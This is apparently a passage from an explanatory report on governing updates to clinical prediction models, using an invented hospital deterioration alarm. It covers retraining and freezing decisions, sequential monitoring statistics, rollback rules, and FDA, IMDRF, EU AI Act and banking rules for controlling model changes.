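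Stopping training when corrections become rarer is much less safe in a hospital, where reviewers can make fewer corrections because they trust the model more. Say a model is wrong on 20% of charts. New reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, so they correct 18% of charts. A few months later they rely on the model more and catch only half, so they correct 10%. The correction rate has almost halved, although the model hasn't changed.

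Agreement can also be low when the model is right. The dermatologists described earlier followed correct advice in only about a tenth of the cases where their own diagnosis was wrong, so improving the model on such cases would raise agreement only slightly. Nurses' agreement with the alerts they see provides no information about patients who had no alert.

A change in agreement is still a good reason to run an audit with reviewers who can't see the model's output. The decision whether to stop should be based on the results of that audit.

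### Leaving a working model alone

A hospital should freeze a version when the likely benefit of another update would not justify the work and the risk of harm. The work includes chart reviews, testing and teaching staff what has changed.

Suppose the alarm's error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month as its data age, and an update is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 150 errors. Over a one-year horizon, the best time to retrain is around the middle. The update would then lower the error rate by up to 0.6 points for six months, preventing about 30 errors among 5,000 patients, which is too few to justify it. Over three years, an update in the middle could lower the rate by 1.8 points for 18 months and prevent about 270 errors, which is enough. It makes sense to freeze the alarm for a year and then reconsider.

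Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, provide a quick check for such decisions. Let $T$ be the number of periods ahead, $L$ the most that one more period of data can change the error rate, and $\alpha$ the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Retraining cannot pay off if

$$T - \sqrt{\alpha/L} < 1.$$

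With about 833 admissions a month, $\alpha$ is 150/833, or 0.18, and $L$ is 0.001. For 12 months, the left side is about −1.4, so the hospital shouldn't retrain. The check is conservative, so passing it doesn't mean retraining is worthwhile.

Many teams instead retrain whenever software detects a change in the data, without considering the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues tested seven datasets, including one on electricity prices. On that dataset, a common detector triggered about one retraining per run, regardless of the retraining cost. The best possible schedule had none when the cost was high and between five and six when it was low. Their own method, which forecasts the performance of future models, came closer to the best schedule in both cases. But it needs a series of past models to learn from, which a hospital with one alarm would have to recreate from old records.

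Faust, Wilson and colleagues think routine retraining may be good practice if a team has time for it (*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*). They maintain Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Its training label is a palliative care consultation, but a high score can prompt that consultation, so routine retraining could reinforce the model's own predictions. Freezing is probably the safer default for such a model.

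A frozen model's data feed still needs maintenance, and the main danger of freezing is that nobody watches the model afterwards. The Control Tower team noticed a gradual fall in the number of troponin blood tests and traced it to a new laboratory code that wasn't linked to the model's existing feature. They linked the code and did not need to retrain.

### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose the hospital compares two equally good versions and treats a difference as real if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. A single comparison gives a false alarm 5% of the time. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows what happens if people repeat the test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of a false alarm is 14%. With ten it is 19%, and with 100 it is 37%. The difference between the versions drifts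 up and down by chance, and each look is another opportunity to catch it at a high point. (Five separate tests on different patients would give 23%. The figure here is lower because the later looks include the earlier patients.)

When the number of looks is known in advance, the remedy is to set a stricter p-value limit at each one. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, the Pocock method for five looks requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien-Fleming method is much stricter at first but allows about 0.04 at the last look, so a study that runs to its planned end loses little statistical power. Either would suit a staged release with five planned reviews. Controlling errors over a long series of versions is a separate problem, and the hospital needs an approval policy such as BAC to handle it.

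Routine monitoring has no planned end. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulates continuous monitoring with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. An ordinary confidence limit soon exceeded that rate, while a limit based on betting did not.

In a simple form of the betting method, reviewers judge ten random alerts each week from the chart as it stood at the time, without knowing that there was an alert. They normally find 38% justified. To detect a fall to 28%, the hospital keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each justified alert multiplies the score by 0.28/0.38, or 0.74, and each unjustified one by 0.72/0.62, or 1.16. If the true share stays at 38%, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence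 Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends as a basis for monitoring. If the share does fall to 28%, the score reaches 20 after about 140 alerts, or 14 weeks.

The score sinks towards zero while the alarm works well, which delays a later warning. The hospital can restart the score at 1 every six months, but each restart carries its own risk of a false warning, of up to 5%. Other sequential methods limit how often false warnings occur. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether loan-risk scores still separate safe borrowers from risky ones, even if defaults rise overall. With monthly checks at the 5% level, it guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false warning. A bank that runs ten such models could still get one every two months on average.

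### Rolling back and withdrawing

A model's performance varies from month to month even when nothing is wrong. A control chart separates this ordinary variation from a real change by plotting a measure over time with limits around its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts, which hospitals already use for other quality control. A result outside the limits should prompt a search for the cause before anyone changes the model.

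The number of missed patients is a good measure for the invented alarm. Unlike the share of alerts that are right, it doesn't get worse when staff respond to alerts and prevent harm. The alarm normally misses about 20 patients a month, and chance alone would rarely take this to 34. A limit of 34 would catch a sudden failure but could overlook a steady rise to 26 for more than a year. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) catches smaller changes by adding up the excess. If $x_t$ is the number of misses in month $t$, the running total is

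$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 23),$$

and the hospital acts when it exceeds 10. Monthly counts of 26, 27, 25 and 28 give totals of 3, 7, 9 and 14, so the chart signals in the fourth month. With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once in seven years, and a rise to 26 misses a month would take about four months to detect. By then, the alarm would have missed about 24 more patients than usual.

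Feng and colleagues simulated a faster example, a blood pressure model whose outcome is known within 15 minutes. The chart signalled a large change after only five patients. For slower outcomes, they suggest also tracking an earlier one, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

Technical faults need quicker checks. Of the 14 sample errors that Faust and colleagues list for Control Tower, most came from databases, servers or software updates, and only one involved a gradual change in the data. Four team members took turns checking the model every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes. The team used colour-coded messages to alert clinicians. Yellow meant that scores might be out of date and clinicians should use their discretion, and red meant that they should not use the tool until the team had fixed it. Two checks a week would be too slow for a deterioration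 alarm, so software should check the alarm's data feed continuously. The alarm normally gives about four alerts a day, and 48 hours without one would occur by chance only about once in two years.

Restoring the previous version helps if the update caused the problem, but if a laboratory code has changed or a new disease has arrived, the old version will probably fail too. The hospital therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model. For this alarm, nurses can work out NEWS by hand, even during a computer failure. They need occasional practice, since those who joined after the alarm's launch may never have used NEWS.

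Someone on duty at night must be able to switch the alarm off without waiting for a committee. Switching it back on can wait for a second person's approval, because staff can use NEWS in the meantime. Feng and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when a company monitors its own product. Even if only the company can repair the model, the hospital should keep the power to turn it off.

### Rules for the hospital alarm

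| Decision | Measure | Limit | Sample | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a training run | Error on the validation set | Five passes without improvement; keep the best version | 2,000 admissions from before the launch | Lead developer |
| End a round of feedback | Gain in sensitivity, then serious errors in an audit | Gain below 2 points over the last 600 labels, and no serious errors | The same 2,000 admissions for the gain; 300 random recent ones for the audit | Senior ward doctor |
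| Freeze for a year | Errors an update would prevent in that year | Fewer than 150 | Six months of patients scored by the current version and a retrained one | Committee of doctors, nurses and a statistician |
| Suspend and use NEWS | Alerts and missing inputs | No alerts for 48 hours, or a vital sign missing from every score for an hour | All scores, checked by software | Duty IT manager |
| Investigate | Alerts that blind reviewers find justified | Betting score of 20, restarted every six months | Ten random alerts a week | Patient safety lead |
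| Roll back if the update is the cause, otherwise suspend | Patients missed | 34 in a month, or a running total above 10 | Every death or transfer to intensive care without an alert | Patient safety lead |
| Withdraw | Share of flagged events that the alarm prevents | The 95% confidence interval rules out a fifth or more | Two years with a random tenth of alerts hidden, analysed once | Medical director |

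The limits are examples, and each hospital has to work out its own. The last rule depends on hiding alerts, so it suits only an alarm whose benefit is uncertain. If the alarm clearly contributed to even one death, the patient safety lead should act immediately, without waiting for a chart.

Hospital size matters most for the rollback rule. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would normally have two misses a month, so even a well-chosen chart would need more than a year to detect a 30% rise. The hospital would do better to pool its counts with other hospitals that use the same model version.

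## Writing the update plan and meeting regulators' conditions

A change plan sets out the hospital's rules for collecting labels, updating the alarm and testing it, and is written before anyone trains the new version. Developers who choose a test after seeing the results tend to choose one their version passes. Writing the plan first prevents this and lets a regulator approve several future updates in one review.

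### One entry for the alarm

Suppose a company sells the invented alarm to ten hospitals, each the size of the first. Six supply training data and the other four supply only test data. All ten hide a random tenth of the alerts, with the approval of their ethics committees. One entry in the company's plan might look like this:

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Re-estimate the weights of the existing features and recalibrate, to reduce false alerts. The features, label, patients and purpose stay the same |
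| Data | Records from before the launch and the last two years at the six training hospitals. Recent patients above the threshold count only if their alert was hidden, with a weight of ten |
| Label | Death, or transfer to intensive care for treatment the ward can't give, within 24 hours |
| Trigger | The yearly review finds that retraining would prevent at least 150 errors a year per hospital |
| Test | Both versions score the same patients for a year at the four test hospitals. The developers can't see these cases |
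| Acceptance limits | Sensitivity within 3 points of both the first and the current version; at least 150 fewer false alerts a year per hospital; higher net benefit; no measured loss above 5 points for men, women, over-75s or patients with infections |
| Release | Two wards for a month, then everywhere, with the old version ready to restore |
| Notice to users | A week ahead: what changed, which patients the alarm now suits better or worse, and what the score means. Every alert shows the version number |
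| If the version fails | Record the result, keep the current version, and test the next candidate on new patients |
| After release | The rollback limits already set, with NEWS as the fallback |

The limits have to be checked against each other. A loss of 3 percentage points of sensitivity means 24 more missed patients a year at each hospital. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless alert, those misses are as bad as 216 needless alerts, more than the 150 the update has to prevent. Without the net benefit limit, an update could meet the plan's other limits and still make the alarm worse.

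The test takes a year because hidden alerts are scarce. If the versions disagree on 6% of events, the old version catches about 96 events that the new one misses, but only about ten of those patients had a hidden alert. Even so, an equally good version has a little over an 80% chance of meeting the sensitivity limit. A year is too long to wait when the scores have drifted, so the plan should have a separate entry that allows recalibration alone, with a shorter test.

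### What the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but not all decision-support software does. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, when deciding what counts, the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice.

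A device manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency wants in such a plan. The agency issued the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The main requirements appear to be the same in both, judging by the summary of the 2025 edition in Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

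A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and states whether software or a person will install them and whether every site will get the same version. The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release for each change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. In the table above, the first row belongs in the description and the other rows belong in the protocol. The comparison of 24 misses with 150 false alerts belongs in the impact assessment.

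One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the invented alarm. A manufacturer of software that detects instability in intensive care patients has a plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original version's. The retrained model meets both conditions, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

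The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Being unable to follow the plan also counts as a deviation. For example, if one of the four test hospitals changed its record system and stopped sending data, the company could no longer run the test it had promised. The company would be wise to name reserve hospitals in the plan, since most changes to a plan also need a new submission. Deciding not to make a permitted change is not a deviation.

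Test cases must be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from several sites that supplied no data for either purpose. They should represent the intended patients, and developers must not have access to them. A manufacturer that wants to reuse test cases has to explain how it will keep developers from learning too much about them. The protocol should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one to guard against bio-creep. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a broken data feed.

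In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard (the labels used as the truth) are independent of the model's errors or correlated with them. When an alarm is in use, these errors are often correlated, because a false alert can lead staff to transfer the patient, and the transfer then makes the alert look correct. A manufacturer could satisfy every rule about separating training and test data and still have this problem at every site. Labels from hidden alerts address the FDA's question well, because a hidden alert cannot prompt a transfer.

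Manufacturers should state in the labelling that the device has a change plan and, after each update, describe what changed. The FDA also recommends that public summaries of authorised devices describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance required to pass them, though manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. A hospital choosing between two alarms should read these summaries to see how far each product may change after purchase.

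### Principles across countries

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators try to align their rules, has adopted nearly the same structure. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) asks that a plan be limited to specific changes within the original purpose, based on risk, supported by evidence, open with users, and managed over the product's whole life. It wants acceptance limits to be clinically meaningful as well as statistically sound. (Its term "Change Plan" means only the part about testing and release, which the FDA calls the protocol.)

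The document doesn't bind any country, and some regulators don't accept such plans at all. Others may define a significant change differently, so the same update could proceed without review in one country but need it in another. The IMDRF acknowledges that submissions with a plan take longer to prepare and are harder to review, which could delay a launch. It suggests that manufacturers submit the plan with their first update instead of with the original product. The extra work a plan requires may be one reason most AI-enabled devices still don't have one.

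### Language models that somebody else updates

A plan works best when the manufacturer controls the model. If a hospital assistant is built on a vendor's language model, the vendor can update the model, and the manufacturer may not know what changed or even that anything did. The manufacturer can also change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Arnold & Porter list prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails among the parts that may change. Storing an expert's correction as an approved example is therefore also an update, and a plan should say who may add one and which tests must follow.

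The FDA asked for advice on these problems in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. Its options for handling a change range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation beforehand. Change plans are one option for changes the manufacturer can anticipate. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, whatever the vendor has shown about the underlying model. Vendors could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models for manufacturers to cite, but they have little incentive.

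There is little precedent for regulated devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that none are on the market, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol. That design makes updates easier to control, because a new language model can change the wording without changing the protocol.

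For a less constrained assistant, the manufacturer should get a contract in which the vendor fixes the model version and promises notice of changes. Innolitics, a consultancy, has proposed running the same test every night to catch changes that the vendor doesn't announce. This is sensible, but developers will soon know those questions well, so they need a separate protected test to approve a new version. The plan also has to cover what happens when the vendor retires the old version. If the replacement fails its test, the only safe option may be to switch the assistant off.

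### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness, some systems used by police and courts, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

Article 15 is unusual in mentioning feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must address any loops that remain. It is unclear whether this requirement covers an alarm that developers retrain by hand once a year. But the same loop arises in either case because it comes from the data, so a careful developer would treat the article as applying.

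Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed that awareness offers limited protection. Recording a clinician's own answer before showing the model's would offer more protection.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act is the European counterpart of the change plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A medical device must also meet EU device law's separate rules on changes.

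The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

### How banks control changes

In American banking, unlike in medicine, no regulator approves a credit model's updates in advance. This approach dates from 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, to have people independent of the developers validate each model and any material changes to it, and to review every model at least once a year. Bank examiners then check whether the process works. A bank can fix a model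 as soon as its own validators agree, so it is important that they be able to reject a change. A lender should confirm which later guidance now applies to it.

SR 11-7 also treats overrides as evidence that a model may need rebuilding, if staff make them often or if they consistently improve on the model's results. Checking whether overrides improve results is better than counting each one as an error, because it takes into account how the overridden cases turned out. But because of selective labels, a lender can check only the overrides that led to a loan.

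The guidance is also mainly meant to protect banks from bad models. When a model wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank loses a little profit, and its records never show the refusal as a mistake. The applicant's protection comes largely from fair-lending law.

### Does review protect patients or delay repairs?

Developers argue that review delays fixes that would help patients. If a fix would let the alarm catch two more patients a month at each of the ten hospitals, a three-month review would leave 60 patients without a warning. But an update that lowered sensitivity by 3 percentage points would miss 60 more patients in the same time, so the argument depends on how often updates do harm and how quickly somebody would notice.

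One question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to small companies, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version of a product and one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and can't predict every failure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers among others, warns that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to useful tools. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, since sharp boundaries encourage companies to design products around them.

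Monitoring can replace some testing before release, but only if it is sensitive enough. At one hospital, the chart of missed patients described earlier would take about a year and a half to detect a rise from 20 misses a month to 22. A similar chart pooling counts from all ten hospitals would take about four months. The choice of measure matters as much, because precautionary transfers can make a worse alarm look better. A regulator that accepts less evidence before release should therefore require pooled data and labels that the alarm couldn't influence.

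Manufacturers can also avoid some delays under the present rules. They can make minor changes without a new submission, as long as they record them in their quality system. Relinking a laboratory code, as the Control Tower team did, would probably count as minor. An authorised plan covers larger changes that the manufacturer could foresee. Delays remain for large, unforeseen changes, where the case for outside review is strongest.

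The opposite objection is that a plan built on accuracy limits can approve updates that don't help patients. There is good evidence for this. AI Consult improved clinicians' notes without a clear benefit to patients, and the radiotherapy example showed how a model's AUC can rise while more patients die.

Outcome trials are impractical for most updates, but there is a stronger case for running one on the first version. A margin of 3 points keeps a new alarm's performance close to the old one's, which is reassuring only if the old one helped patients. For a model that guides treatment, regulators could reasonably ask for evidence that the first version helps patients before they authorise the update plan.

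Plans can also include a check on what staff do. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to try the new version. For the alarm, the company could add a limit to the release row, such as no fall in the share of correct alerts that bring a doctor to the bedside within 30 minutes. Meeting that limit wouldn't prove that patients do better, but the check would detect an update that nurses have stopped trusting, which a test on stored records would miss.
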